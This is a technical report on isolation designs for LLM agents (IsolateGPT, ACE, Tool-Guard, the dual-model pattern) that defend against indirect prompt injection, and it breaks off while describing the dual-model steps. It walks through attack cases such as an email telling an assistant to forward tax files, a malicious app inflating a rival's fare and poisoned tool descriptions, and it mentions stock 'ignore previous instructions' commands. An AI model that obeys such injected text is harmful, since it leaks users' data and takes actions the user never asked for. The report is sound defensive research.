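# Isolation architectures for LLM agents: designs, protection and the cost of rebuilding an agent around them

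## How an agent runs a request, and where separation can be added

An LLM agent is a program in which a large language model chooses tool calls in a loop and reads their results. A tool is a function the agent can call, for example to send an email or run a command. Many agents also accept apps, which are third-party packages of tools, each with a natural-language description that the model reads. In the usual design, the user's request, the app descriptions and every document the agent opens go into one body of text, and the model uses all of it to choose its next action. An isolation architecture instead splits the agent into components that run separately and communicate only through interfaces that ordinary code enforces, so text that reaches one component cannot freely steer the others.

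The main reason to isolate parts of an agent is to defend against indirect prompt injection, an attack in which the model follows instructions contained in text the agent reads, such as an email or web page. Tracing one request through an ordinary agent shows how the attack gets in.

### One request through an ordinary agent

A user who has installed an email app and a cloud drive app asks an agent to "email John the annual report from my cloud drive". *ISOLATEGPT* (Wu, Roesner and colleagues, 2024) uses a longer version of this request to explain how such systems work.

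Before the model does anything, the agent program assembles a prompt. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, does this, and an office assistant would work in much the same way. The prompt opens with a system message, the tool definitions and the developer's standing instructions. Each tool definition gives the tool's name, a description in plain English and its parameters. Notes on the local environment follow, and the user's message comes last. Most items have a role (system, developer, user or assistant, from highest to lowest priority) that indicates how much weight the model should give them.

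The program sends this prompt to the model. The model returns either a final reply or a tool call, in this case a call to search the drive for "annual report". The model has no direct access to the drive. It outputs text that names a tool and its arguments, and the agent program runs the call with the access the user has granted. The program then appends the result, a file name and an identifier, to the prompt and queries the model again. In Codex, the new prompt begins with the entire old prompt, unchanged.

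The model does not yet have John's address, so it calls the email app's search tool, and the program appends the messages that the search returned. A third call sends the email with the file attached. The email app reports success, the program appends that report, and the model writes a short confirmation for the user. Since this output contains no tool call, the loop ends.

Real tasks can run much longer. Bolin mentions hundreds of tool calls in a single turn, and the next turn's prompt includes the messages and tool calls from earlier turns. An email that the agent opened in the morning may therefore still be in the prompt in the afternoon. Codex replaces the accumulated text with a shorter version only when the text passes a length threshold.

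By the time the agent sends the report, at least five kinds of author have contributed to the context (the text the model processes at each step).

| Text in the context | Who can write it |
|---|---|
| System message and standing instructions | The companies that supply the model and the agent |
| Tool and app descriptions | The agent's developer and the developer of each installed app |
| The request about John | The user |
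| Results from the drive | Anyone who can place or share a file there |
| Results from the inbox | Anyone who knows the user's email address |

*The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a review of attacks and defences, classes the system and user prompts as trusted and tool results as untrusted. A conventional program would receive these inputs through separate interfaces, but an agent puts them in one context with textual separators, and the model processes them as a single sequence. Labelling the inputs with roles, such as system and user, adds little separation, because the labels work only to the extent that the model has been trained to respect them.

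The agent also uses a single set of permissions for everything it does. The program executes whichever call the model emits, and a call prompted by the user's request looks the same as one prompted by a sentence in an email.

Suppose the search for John's address also returns a stranger's message that mentions John in the subject line. Its body tells the assistant to collect the tax documents from the drive and forward them to an outside address. The email and drive apps have both worked as intended, but their tools are in the same prompt. If the model follows these instructions, its next call reads the drive and the one after that sends the documents to the attacker, who never had access to the drive and only had to send a message. Wu and colleagues describe this danger for a user who wants to attach a drive file to an email reply.

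*Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) explains that it is hard to make a model ignore instructions in everything except the user's request, because an agent often has to pick up instructions as it works. Tool documentation, for example, is meant to change the agent's behaviour, since the agent must learn from it how to use the tool. Similarly, an agent asked to summarise a ticket on GitLab, a site for software projects, may find that the ticket depends on a second one and sensibly summarise both. Christodorescu and colleagues distinguish such an adjustment from an injection by where the instruction came from and how far it changes the task. An ordinary agent has no dependable record of where an instruction came from.

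### Four sources of harm

The stranger's email is one of four ways the request can go wrong, and a design that stops one may do nothing about the others.

The app itself may be malicious. Its description usually enters the prompt before the user asks for anything, so it can affect requests that don't need the app. Wu and colleagues give the example of a ride-sharing app that directs the model to inflate a competitor's fare whenever the user compares prices. In John's report example, a PDF converter's description could say that every attachment must pass through the converter first, which would get it a copy of the file without attacking the email app or the drive.

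Malicious content can also reach the agent through a legitimate app, as the stranger's email did. This is indirect prompt injection in the strict sense, and vetting the app does not help because the app itself is not at fault. Shared files, product reviews and web pages can also carry such content.

Sometimes the model misreads vague instructions without any attacker involved. Wu and colleagues imagine a user who has installed a fiction-writing app, which tells the model to be imaginative, and a symptom-diagnosis app, which tells it to be objective. With both instructions in one context, either app may behave like the other. The model might also give a travel app the personal data it collected for the diagnosis app, since both ask for "personal data" but mean different things by it. With John's report, the model might make a more mundane mistake, such as choosing the wrong one of two contacts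 called John, or a draft saved next to the final report.

The last source is harmful code that a tool runs. If the annual report exists only as a spreadsheet, the agent may write or download a script to convert it. That script can read anything the machine allows it to, including saved passwords, without making another tool call that the agent program would see. Christodorescu and colleagues' eleven case studies of attacks on agents include arbitrary command execution in the coding agent Amp and leaks of secrets from another coding agent, Devin.

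In practice, these sources of harm combine. For example, a poisoned web page may cause the model to run a harmful script, in which case the harm originates in the page's content and the script carries it out.

### Three places to separate

Designers can cut the ordinary agent apart at three points.

The first place where separation can be added is between apps. Each app gets its own context, and a trusted component passes messages between them, as in IsolateGPT, a system by Wu and colleagues. This addresses the threat of a malicious app, because that app's text is no longer in the context where the model works with other apps.

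Another way to add separation is to keep planning away from untrusted data. The planner, the model that decides which tools to call and in what order, works from the user's request and does not read the emails or files that the tools return. CaMeL is one such design. This separation addresses malicious content that passes through an honest app, because content the planner never reads cannot add a step to the plan.

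The remaining place to add separation is between running code and the host machine, where a sandbox limits the files, network addresses and system calls available to the code. If a tool runs harmful code, that code can damage or steal only what is inside the sandbox.

None of the three prevents misreadings. Separation between apps limits the data a misreading can involve, because what the user told the diagnosis app is not in the travel app's context, where the model could use it by mistake. But a model that takes "John" for the wrong contact will make the same error in an isolated agent, so the error has to be caught another way, such as by asking the user to confirm the recipient.

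One kind of separation also cannot replace another. Codex has a sandbox, but Bolin states that it covers only the shell tool that Codex provides. Tools that connect through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for linking agents to outside services, run outside this sandbox and need their own safeguards. A sandbox would not have stopped the stranger's email either, because the attack needs no code beyond the calls to read the drive and send mail, and the user has allowed the agent to make both.

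An add-on defence leaves the loop as it was. A developer might put a filter in front of the model to screen incoming emails, switch to a model that its maker has retrained to resist injected instructions, or check each tool call before it runs. These defences are attractive because nobody has to rebuild the agent, but those that depend on a model's judgement are not guaranteed to work. Christodorescu and colleagues point out that a monitor that correctly blocks unauthorised access 99% of the time still fails 1% of the time, and an attacker can search for those failures.

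An isolation architecture differs from an add-on in that it changes the agent's loop, but this difference alone does not determine which is stronger. A tool-call check written in ordinary code can be as strict as any isolated component. Isolated agents also still contain models, and although ordinary code controls what passes between components, it does not control what a model concludes inside its own component.

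Operating systems and browsers isolated untrusted programs from each other long before LLM agents existed. On traditional desktop operating systems, every application ran with the user's full privileges, so any application could read the others' files. Mobile systems, and later desktop ones, began to isolate applications and give them defined interfaces for communicating. When websites grew from simple documents into programs, browser makers first relied on access rules such as the same-origin policy, which restricts what a script from one site can read from another. Wu and colleagues recount that these rules proved inadequate and that browsers went on to place sites in separate processes, most recently with Chrome's Site Isolation.

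The precedent supports the general approach more than any particular design. A browser can identify the address a script came from, whereas the source of an instruction in an agent's context is hard to establish. Phone apps exchange structured messages that the system can check, while LLM apps exchange natural language. Wu and colleagues note that an LLM app also needs a good deal of information about its surroundings, including which other apps exist and what the user said earlier, so isolating it completely would make it much less useful. Most of the design effort in isolated agents goes into letting the right information through.

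There are other ways to divide up the subject. Jing, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety*, a survey from July 2026, use five boundaries:

- user and agent, where a user's text may gain the authority of the developer's instructions
- agent and tool, where the agent gains access to outside capabilities
- agent and execution, where a decision becomes a real action
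- agent and agent, where several agents exchange messages
- system and environment, where web pages, emails and documents come in

They assign each failure to the first boundary where isolation breaks and treat everything afterwards as propagation. Crossing a boundary is a violation only when the thing that crosses has more trust, authority, capability or access to stored state than the interface allows. By this rule, the stranger's email is a failure at the boundary between system and environment, and the theft from the drive is propagation. Malicious output from a tool's interface belongs to the agent–tool boundary, and generated code that reads credentials belongs to the agent–execution boundary. The scheme works well for locating where an attack began, but it is a less direct guide to what to build, because keeping untrusted data away from the planner deals with failures at more than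 one of the five boundaries.

### How researchers measure an agent's security

Evaluations of all these defences measure attack success rate, the share of attempted attacks that achieve the attacker's goal, and utility, the share of legitimate tasks that the agent completes. Either figure means little alone, because an agent that refuses every request has an attack success rate of zero. Low capability can also keep the attack success rate low. In *AgentDojo*, Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found that the more capable models of the time tended to be easier to attack, and suggested that weak models often failed to carry out the attacker's task even when the injection had worked.

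Two benchmarks from 2024 supply many of the published numbers. *InjecAgent* (Zhan, Liang and colleagues, 2024) pairs 17 user requests with 62 attacker instructions to get 1,054 test cases. Thirty of the attacker instructions cause direct harm, for instance by unlocking the user's front door, and the other 32 steal data. Each test assumes that the agent has already called the right tool, and gives the model a tool result that contains the attacker's instruction. A direct-harm attack succeeds if the model's next action is the harmful call. A data-theft attack succeeds if the model both fetches the data and sends it out, and GPT-4 simulates the response of the tool that fetches it. The main published score excludes invalid outputs, such as badly formatted ones. This lets researchers compare models of uneven quality, but the denominator differs from model to model.

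InjecAgent thus tests only how the model acts right after reading a poisoned result. It is a poor measure of whether an agent can plan and finish a task, and it is hard to apply to isolation architectures, some of which are designed to keep the planner from reading such a result.

AgentDojo runs the entire loop. Its first version has 97 user tasks in four simulated settings: an office workspace, Slack, a travel agency and a bank. The workspace has an inbox, a calendar and a cloud drive, so it resembles the situation of the user with John's report. Debenedetti and colleagues pair every user task with every attacker goal in the same setting. The workspace's 40 tasks and 6 goals give 240 cases, and the four settings together give 629. The benchmark has since grown to more than 900 combinations, according to *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026).

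AgentDojo reports three figures. Benign utility is the fraction of user tasks that the agent solves when nobody attacks. Utility under attack is the fraction of security cases in which the agent solves the user's task without adversarial side effects. The targeted attack success rate is the fraction of security cases in which the attacker's goal is met. Ordinary code computes all three by inspecting the state of the simulated environment, for example by checking whether a particular email was sent. Debenedetti and colleagues did not use a language model as judge because an injection that misleads the agent might also mislead the judge.

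Scores on both benchmarks have changed a great deal since 2024, when 24% of InjecAgent's attacks succeeded against an agent based on GPT-4, and 47% did when they included a stock command to ignore previous instructions. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) reports that frontier models have saturated such fixed-attack benchmarks since autumn 2025 but still follow injected instructions when the attacks adapt to them.

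A low score on AgentDojo's original attacks is therefore weak evidence of safety. In *On Task, Off Track*, Gong, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested seven models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, with "near-miss" attacks that stay close to what the user wanted, such as scheduling a payment for the wrong day. With three attempts per case, AgentDojo's attacks succeeded 1.5% to 5.9% of the time, depending on the model, and the near-miss attacks succeeded 7.5% to 32.4% of the time. Some of that gap may come from scoring, because Gong and colleagues checked the near-miss attacks by the tool call and AgentDojo's by the final state of the environment. The scoring method also affected results in *INFUSE* (2026), a separate benchmark with 40 tasks, where a language-model judge counted 19.6% of attack runs as compromised and a rule-based check counted 15.4%.

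A benchmark's choice of tasks can also make a defence look better than it is. *AgentDyn* (2026) criticises existing benchmarks for using simple requests and for including no helpful instructions in the material the agent reads. Wang and colleagues make a related complaint about context-dependent tasks, in which the agent's next step depends on what it reads while working. If a benchmark has few of these tasks, a defence can discard every instruction in a document and lose little utility. Several isolation architectures do something close to this. In tests of ten defences on five models, *AutoDojo* (2026) found that under-specified user tasks, such as "email John the annual report" with no address or file name, were particularly vulnerable to attack.

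## Separating third-party apps from one another

The easiest way for an agent to accept apps from outside developers is to put them all in one conversation with one model, as ChatGPT does. In *Confused ChatGPT*, Wang, Jha and Lin (2026) counted 888 apps in ChatGPT's directory by May 2026 and found that the apps a user connects share a single chat context, with no isolation between them. IsolateGPT, which Wu and colleagues presented at the NDSS security conference in 2025, keeps the apps separate.

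Wu and colleagues assume that the model and the machine running the agent are not hostile, although injected text can still mislead the model. They do not trust the apps or the content the apps handle.

### The hub and its spokes

IsolateGPT has a hub-and-spoke layout, with a trusted hub and a spoke for each app. The hub has three parts. The operator is code that follows a fixed sequence of steps and contains no model. The planner is a model that identifies the apps needed for a request. The memory stores the user's past interactions with every app, along with summaries and facts that a model has extracted from them.

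A spoke has a similar structure. It contains the app, an operator that doesn't use a model, a memory of the user's interactions with the app, and a model that carries out the app's instructions. Because each spoke has its own model, one app can use a model tuned for medical questions while the others use a general one.

Suppose the user asks IsolateGPT to email John the annual report. The hub operator passes the request to the planner, along with the earlier conversation and descriptions of the available apps. The planner selects the email app as the primary app and the cloud drive as a secondary app that may have to help. If two email apps could do the job, the operator prompts the user to choose. The operator then searches the hub's memory for data the email app will need, such as John's address, and requests the user's permission to share it. It starts the email app's spoke and hands over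 the request only after these steps.

The model inside the spoke writes its own step-by-step plan. If it lacks information, the spoke's operator sends a request to the hub, which either shows the user the stored data it proposes to share or prompts the user for the answer. The user must also approve the finished email, because IsolateGPT requires explicit consent before any irreversible action.

All messages between components go from operator to operator. Wu and colleagues built the operators without models so that text written by an app could not change where the messages go. The model in a spoke may still be misled, but it cannot send messages directly to another app.

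### How one app gets help from another

The email app needs a file from the drive, but its spoke has no record of the drive app. When IsolateGPT starts a spoke, it gives the spoke's model a list of functions that apps across the whole platform can perform, such as web browsing or scheduling meetings. The list does not reveal which apps the user has installed, because a malicious app could use that information to identify the user.

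The exchange then has six steps:

1. The email spoke's operator asks the hub operator for a function, in this case fetching a file.
2. The hub operator finds an app that offers the function and sends back the format for a request and the format of the expected response. If several apps qualify, or the user has to install one, it asks the user.
3. The email spoke's operator writes a request in that format, with help from its model, and sends it to the hub.
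4. The hub operator relays the request to the drive spoke.
5. The drive spoke's operator checks the format and passes the request to its own model, which uses the drive app. The operator checks the format of the result and sends it to the hub.
6. The hub operator relays the response to the email spoke, whose operator checks it again before the model reads it.

The protocol's diagram marks steps 1, 3 and 5 as needing the user's consent, but the written description requires consent for the relays in steps 4 and 6. The difference matters little in practice because in both versions the user can stop a message before it reaches the other app.

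Each app must declare the data types of the requests and responses for every function it offers to other apps, and Wu and colleagues assume that the app store reviews these declarations. Operators drop any message that does not match the declared types. A date or an integer leaves hardly any room for a hidden instruction, so Wu and colleagues suggest that spokes could validate such values without involving the user. They include URLs in this group, which seems too lenient because a URL can carry a lot of text. They know of no reliable automatic check for free text, so the user has to read those messages.

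The formats also contain a temporary identifier for the app at the other end. The hub uses it to track which apps are communicating, so an app cannot fake a collaboration that the hub never arranged. The identifier also hides the other app's name, although a determined attacker might infer it from indirect clues.

To help the user decide, the hub compares each request with the plan it made at the start. If the plan did not include the two apps working together, the permission dialog carries a warning. This would work well if the user had only asked for a summary of the inbox and the email app then requested files from the drive. It seems weaker for John's report, where the plan already includes the email app using the drive. If a stranger's email prompted a request for the tax documents, that request would come from an expected pair of apps. As Wu and colleagues describe it, the comparison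 concerns which apps take part, so the user would have to notice that the file is the wrong one.

### Permissions and process limits

IsolateGPT asks the user to decide which app performs a function, whether two apps may exchange data, and whether an app may send data to a remote server. Asking every time would soon tire the user, so the user can choose how long each decision applies.

A one-time permission applies to a single action. A session permission lasts until the system shuts down, which suits an email app that checks a calendar several times while arranging a meeting. A permanent permission lasts until the user revokes it, and is the riskiest because an attacker may later take over an app that was harmless when the user approved it. IsolateGPT does not offer permanent permission for irreversible actions, so a user who has permanently allowed the email and drive apps to exchange files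 would still see an outgoing email before it was sent.

IsolateGPT runs the hub and every spoke as separate operating-system processes, as Chrome does with websites, to stop one app's code from reading another's memory, which would make these rules useless. On Linux, seccomp limits the system calls each process can make, for example to reading and writing approved files and exiting. Setrlimit caps the process's processor time, its memory and the size of the files it creates.

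An app can send network requests only to its own root domain. An app from example.com could contact any address under example.com but not another company's server. This keeps a benign app from sending data to an unrelated site. A malicious app can still send data to its developer, who controls the root domain, unless the user denies permission for outgoing data.

### The ride app that inflates a rival's fare

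Wu and colleagues built two ride-sharing apps to test the design, an honest one called Metro Hail and a malicious one called Quick Ride. Quick Ride included instructions for the model to add $10 to whatever fare Metro Hail reported. The researchers installed both apps in IsolateGPT and in VanillaGPT, a system they wrote with the same features but no isolation, and asked each system for the cheaper ride.

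In VanillaGPT, one model had both apps in its context, and it followed Quick Ride's instruction to raise Metro Hail's fare. In IsolateGPT, the planner determined that neither app needed data from the other, so the hub did not let them interact. Each app's model calculated a fare in its own spoke, and Quick Ride's instruction could not change Metro Hail's fare because that fare was not in Quick Ride's spoke. A model in a vanilla spoke, Wu and colleagues' term for a spoke with no app, then compared the two unaltered fares.

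Three other case studies used situations described in the previous section: a malicious email that asks for files from the drive, a travel app that receives health data, and a fiction-writing app installed beside a symptom checker. IsolateGPT prevented the harm in all three. In the fiction case, the app's instructions stayed in its own spoke without any action from the user. In the email and travel cases, protection depended on the user denying a permission request, and testers reproducing the results are instructed to deny it. Denying the request in the travel case left the booking incomplete, so the user had to type in the missing details.

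### The test with 1,598 attacks

For a larger test, Wu and colleagues used InjecAgent's 1,054 cases, in the version that adds a stock command to ignore previous instructions. They also wrote 544 cases in which the attacker tries to get data from the system's own memory. They reset the system after each attack.

On VanillaGPT, 20.2% of the 1,598 attacks succeeded, and the model itself resisted most of the others. Attempts to steal data from another app succeeded most often, at 33.0% to 35.9% depending on the kind of data, while attempts to cause financial harm succeeded 9.8% of the time. In IsolateGPT, 7.6% of the attacks reached a permission dialog, each of which contained a warning.

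The 7.6% figure is the share of attacks that reached the user, who could then allow or refuse them, so comparing it with 20.2% does not show that isolation cut the attack success rate by almost two thirds. The actual rate could be anywhere from zero, if users refused every flagged request, to 7.6%, if they clicked "allow" each time out of habit. The test involved no real users, so it can't show where in that range the rate would fall.

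The perfect warning rate is also partly due to the benchmark. Each InjecAgent request needs exactly one app, and the attack tries to bring in a different one, so almost any request to another app is outside the hub's plan. Attacks on tasks that legitimately use two apps, like the one about John's report, would be a harder test of the warning. Wu and colleagues also report the warning rate only for attacks. If the hub often flagged legitimate requests too, users would learn to ignore the warnings.

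Much of the same team later studied how people make such decisions. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked 205 participants what a fictional personal assistant should be allowed to share in various situations. Participants often granted too much or too little. The researchers argue that neither of the usual permission models suits agents, because nobody knows at installation what data future requests will need, and asking for permission at run time interrupts users too often.

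The proposed assistant predicts what the user would decide. It combines a language model, given examples of the user's past choices, with a method that draws on the choices of similar users. Its predictions matched participants' decisions 85.1% of the time, rising to 94.4% when it was limited to its most confident predictions. With no history for a user, accuracy was 66.9%. Such an assistant would save IsolateGPT's users many dialogs, but at 85.1% accuracy it gets roughly one decision in seven wrong. It also predicts preferences about sharing data, which is a different task from detecting that an attacker wrote the request.

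### Correctness, speed and money

Wu and colleagues measured function and speed on 103 queries from four benchmarks by LangChain, which makes a framework for building agents. In the single-app benchmark, the agent has to type a string with a typewriter app. In the multiple-app benchmark, it has to do the same with 26 apps, one for each letter of the alphabet. In the collaboration benchmark, it answers questions about a small relational database, and in the no-app benchmark, the model extracts structured data from emails.

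IsolateGPT and VanillaGPT had nearly the same correctness scores on the tasks that involved apps. Both gave the right final answer on all the typing tasks and 95% of the database questions. On email extraction, which was scored by similarity to a reference text, IsolateGPT got 0.70 and VanillaGPT 0.71. Splitting up the agent therefore did not break these tasks, although typing letters is very different from office work.

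IsolateGPT's best-known speed result is that its overhead was under 30% for 75.73% of queries (78 of 103), though its mean times look less favorable. Later surveys, including *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), repeat the 75.73% figure.

| Type of query | Queries | VanillaGPT, mean time | IsolateGPT, mean time | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single app | 20 | 32.0 s | 39.2 s | 22% |
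| Multiple apps | 20 | 30.3 s | 65.3 s | 116% |
| Collaborating apps | 21 | 24.7 s | 49.3 s | 99% |
| No app | 42 | 19.5 s | 21.4 s | 10% |

The largest group of queries used no app, and another 20 used only one. Together these make up 60% of the test, and they are the queries that least need apps to be separated. Weighting the four means by the number of queries gives an overall increase of about 56%. For the 41 queries with more than one app, the time slightly more than doubled. That figure is a better guide than 30% for a developer whose users mostly combine apps.

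Nearly all the extra time went into planning and retrieving memory. In the multiple-app queries, the spokes accounted for about 80% of it and the hub for 17%. The spokes plan slowly because each one has to consider every function on the platform in case it needs help. The number of apps also affected the time. Queries that used ten or more apps took 126.7 seconds on average, up from 58.0.

Wu and colleagues started every spoke from scratch for each query, but a system in regular use could keep its spokes running. They also suggest doing some of the planning in parallel and showing each spoke only the functions it is likely to need. These changes should help, but nobody has measured their effect in this test.

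On a 10% sample of the queries, IsolateGPT cost 1.85 times as much as VanillaGPT. All these tests used GPT-4 (version 0613, from June 2023). Current models are faster and cheaper, so the times in seconds are out of date. The ratios may hold up better, since much of the overhead comes from additional model calls, but a new model could change those too.

The timings exclude the time users spend reading and answering permission dialogs. In the speed test, the system granted every permission automatically, while the case studies on stolen and misdirected data assume a user who reads the warnings and refuses. No experiment measures both the protection a careful user provides and the time that user takes. If a request produces three dialogs and the user needs ten seconds to read each one, that adds half a minute, which is more than the average overhead in any row of the table except the one for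 multiple apps.

### Weak points in the hub

IsolateGPT aims to keep an attack on one app from spreading to others. It does not try to prevent attacks inside a single app, so a malicious email can still take over the email app's model and misuse whatever that app is allowed to do.

The hub's planner also reads the description of every available app. Wu and colleagues treat those descriptions as vetted, which is a large assumption in a system meant for untrusted apps. A malicious developer would start with the description, because it reaches the one component that decides which other apps to use.

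In *ACE* (NDSS 2026), Li, Mallick and colleagues tested these weaknesses on IsolateGPT's public code, using the same two ride apps. They found that a malicious description could make the planner leave out the rival app, and that the text an app returns goes unchecked to a model in the hub that decides what to do next. Through that text, a malicious app could stop a request before the rival's fare arrived, or cause the rival's fare to be misreported.

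The last of these is the harm that IsolateGPT had prevented in its demonstration. Wu and colleagues describe a hub operator without a model and a separate empty spoke that combines the results, while Li and colleagues describe a manager in the hub with its own model. Whichever component combines the results, a model has to read text from two competing apps together, and isolating the apps' own models from each other cannot protect that step. Type checks would have helped if the apps had to return a fare as a number, but they do little when an app returns sentences.

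### ACE: planning before the apps come into view

Li and colleagues instead propose ACE (Abstract-Concrete-Execute), a system that writes the whole plan before any component looks at the installed apps.

The abstract planner is a model that receives the user's request and, optionally, a trusted note about the agent's setting. It first invents the apps that the task would need. For John's report, these might be apps to find a file, look up a contact and send an email. Each invented app has a name, a description, and fixed types for its inputs and outputs. The planner then writes a short program that calls these apps, using a restricted form of Python that excludes file access, modifiable lists and code that generates more code.

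Next, the concrete planner matches each invented app to a real one. It uses a similarity score to remove installed apps that are clearly irrelevant. A model then compares the invented app with each remaining candidate separately, so it does not see the description of Quick Ride when it considers Metro Hail. If the types differ slightly, for example in the order of their arguments, the model also writes a translation between them.

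When several apps fit the same role, ACE prefers the plan that needs fewer privileges, according to *ACE* (2025), an earlier and longer version of the paper. It prefers one plan to another only if the first plan's privileges are a strict subset of the second's. For example, ACE prefers a plan that needs file access to one that needs file and network access, but it cannot rank a plan that needs only file access against one that needs only network access.

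Before running anything, ACE checks where the data will go. This is information-flow control, which labels data by source or secrecy and blocks actions that would use it against a policy. A label can be a set of categories such as medical, financial and personal. Combining two pieces of data (written ⊔) gives a label with the categories of both. Data may flow from one label to another (written ⊑) only if the second contains every category in the first. For a call to an app with clearance f and inputs labelled x₁ to xₙ, the rule is

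x₁ ⊔ x₂ ⊔ … ⊔ xₙ ⊑ f

ACE rejects a plan that would pass bank details labeled "financial" to an email app cleared only for "personal" data. The check also tracks indirect leaks. If a plan sets a variable to 0 or 1 depending on a secret value, that variable takes on the secret's label. Within loops, ACE repeats the analysis until the labels stop changing.

During execution, each app runs in its own container (a restricted environment for a program) and exchanges data only with a central orchestrator. The plan's program treats each app's output as a value of the declared type, and no model reads that output to decide what to do next. When Li and colleagues repeated their attacks, the malicious ride app returned a sentence where the plan expected a number. ACE reported a type error for that app and still showed the other app's fare.

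ACE protects the sequence of steps better than the accuracy of the data that apps return. In the example of John's report, a stranger's email could not add a step to the finished program, but it might still affect a value. If the plan takes John's address from the inbox, a forged message could supply the wrong address, which would pass the check as long as it was text of the right type.

On InjecAgent, none of the 1,054 attacks caused ACE to call the attacker's app, whichever model it used. This follows almost directly from ACE's design. Utility scores varied much more between models. ACE called the right app and ran it without an error in 83.6% of cases with GPT-4o, but in only about 60% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet or Qwen-2.5-72B. These scores do not measure whether the output was correct. On Agent Security Bench, another set of prompt-injection tests, ACE called an attacker's app 3 times in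 2,000 trials. Li and colleagues do not count these as failures, because each time the app suited the user's task and the injection played no part. However, they show that ACE can choose an attacker's app if its description suits the task.

ACE and IsolateGPT have also run LangChain's typing and database tasks. With GPT-4.1, ACE got 95% right on the typing tasks with a single tool, 80% with 26 tools, and 85.7% on the database tasks. IsolateGPT had scored 100%, 100% and 95% with the much older GPT-4. The experiments were not identical, but ACE probably scored lower despite its newer model because it is difficult to plan for tools that the planner cannot see.

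Li and colleagues report that ACE took 11.73 seconds on the single-tool tasks and IsolateGPT took 39.21. This gap is weak evidence about the two architectures, because even VanillaGPT, which has no isolation, took 32.0 seconds on those tasks with the old model. With GPT-4.1, the average ACE query cost $0.01 with one tool, $0.10 on the database and $0.27 with 26 tools, because the concrete planner has to consider many pairs of invented and installed apps.

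ACE also requires a good deal of work from the user. Someone has to label every source of data, including the request itself, and the privacy check will miss leaks from unlabelled sources. ACE does not cover attacks that break out of a container or infer secrets from side effects. It handles one request at a time, with no follow-up questions. Because Python is hard to analyse formally, Li and colleagues do not claim to have proved that the privacy check catches every leak.

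A plan written in advance is also less flexible. According to *From Models to Services* (2026), a review of security for hosted models, IsolateGPT and CaMeL, another design that keeps untrusted data away from its planner, cannot do tasks whose control flow must depend on untrusted data. This description fits ACE better than IsolateGPT, whose spokes go on planning as their apps return results. That helps with such tasks but also exposes the spokes to attack. ACE can branch on a returned value, for instance to check whether two people live in the same city, but only if the planner foresaw the branch, so it cannot open a file and follow the instructions in it.

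### Poisoned tool descriptions

Malicious descriptions are a problem even for agents without an app store. In *cross-tool description poisoning*, an attacker changes the description of an unimportant tool, such as a weather service, so that the planner misuses a sensitive one, such as a bank transfer. The attack can work even if the agent never calls the weather tool. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested it against five existing defences in *Think Twice Before You Act*, including warnings in the system prompt and a filter that removes irrelevant tools, and found that it still often worked. Those defences mainly target text in a tool's output, whereas tool descriptions are in the planner's context at every step.

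ACE avoids the problem by hiding all descriptions from the abstract planner. Tool-Guard, by Shi and colleagues, keeps the ordinary loop, in which the planner chooses one call at a time, and separates the descriptions only when something looks wrong.

Tool-Guard divides the tools into two lists, Others and Influenced, and all tools start in Others. At each step, it prompts the planner for the next action twice, once with the tool descriptions from each list. The planner can output that no tool is suitable. If only one output contains a tool call, Tool-Guard uses that call. If both do, it picks one by a fixed rule or at random.

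Before the call runs, a model checks it in two ways. The alignment check uses the user's request and the calls approved so far to judge whether this call is a sensible next step. The suspicion check also uses the results of earlier calls, to judge whether the arguments come from either the user or those results. An account number that appears in neither should fail. Neither check includes the tool descriptions, so the poisoned text in them cannot reach the model directly.

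If a call fails, Tool-Guard moves the tool that the call would have used to the Influenced list and plans again. That tool is usually not the malicious one. In the bank example, the transfer tool moves, while the poisoned weather description stays on the other list. The planner therefore no longer sees the injected instruction when it next considers a transfer. The user can still send money, because the transfer tool remains available. Tool-Guard stops after three attempts at the same call.

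Shi and colleagues tested Tool-Guard on AgentDojo's 97 user tasks, with about 40% of the tools poisoned. Over five runs, the average attack success rate was 0.82% with GPT-4o-mini, 1.54% with GPT-4o and 0.40% with Gemini 2.5 Flash. Attacks that fail can still disrupt a fair amount of the agent's work. Utility ranged from 61.8% to 69.1% without an attack, but under attack it fell to 56.6% with GPT-4o-mini, 54.9% with GPT-4o and 38.2% with Gemini.

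Even without a defence, attacks on GPT-4o-mini succeeded on only 10 of the 97 tasks (10.31%). Shi and colleagues also let attackers adapt to the defence. Rewording the descriptions to get past the two checks did not help the attackers. An automated method that repeatedly refined the poisoned text raised the undefended success rate to 15.45% and succeeded on two tasks against Tool-Guard.

An agent with Tool-Guard used about 1.5 times as many tokens as one with no defence and took about 3.7 times as long. Without an attack, the average time for a banking task rose from 4.0 to 14.8 seconds, and for a travel task from 11.7 to 40.5 seconds. Tool-Guard needs no user approval, so its timings, unlike IsolateGPT's, include all the time spent on the decision.

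Tool-Guard is only partly an isolation architecture as defined in this report. Ordinary code keeps the two lists apart, but a model decides when a tool moves between them, and the planner sees every tool description together until a call fails. An ablation by Shi and colleagues shows that the checks stopped the attacks, while the isolation let the agent finish the user's task afterwards. With GPT-4o, the full system had an attack success rate of 2.06% and a utility under attack of 58.8%. When they kept the checks but removed the separate lists, the attack success rate stayed at 2.06% and utility dropped to 26.8%.

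## Keeping untrusted data away from planning

Hiding or separating tool descriptions does not protect against the stranger's email in the example of John's report, because the email reaches the agent as ordinary data through an app that is not malicious. Another group of designs controls whether the planner reads such data at all, but a planner that cannot read it has to work without information that an ordinary agent would use.

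### The dual-model pattern

Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed splitting the work between two models. The planner, which he calls the privileged model, receives the user's request and can call tools. The quarantined model reads emails, web pages and other untrusted text but cannot call tools. A controller, ordinary software, runs the tool calls and stores their results.

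The planner refers to those results by name only. If the user asks for a summary of the latest email, the agent goes through these steps:

1. The planner requests the latest email. The controller fetches it, stores it as $VAR1 and tells the planner only the variable's name.
2. The planner requests a summary of $VAR1. The controller inserts the email's text into a prompt for the quarantined model.
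3. The controller stores the summary as $VAR2, again without showing it to the planner.
4. The planner writes a reply that contains the name $VAR2, and the controller replaces the name with the summary when it displays the reply.

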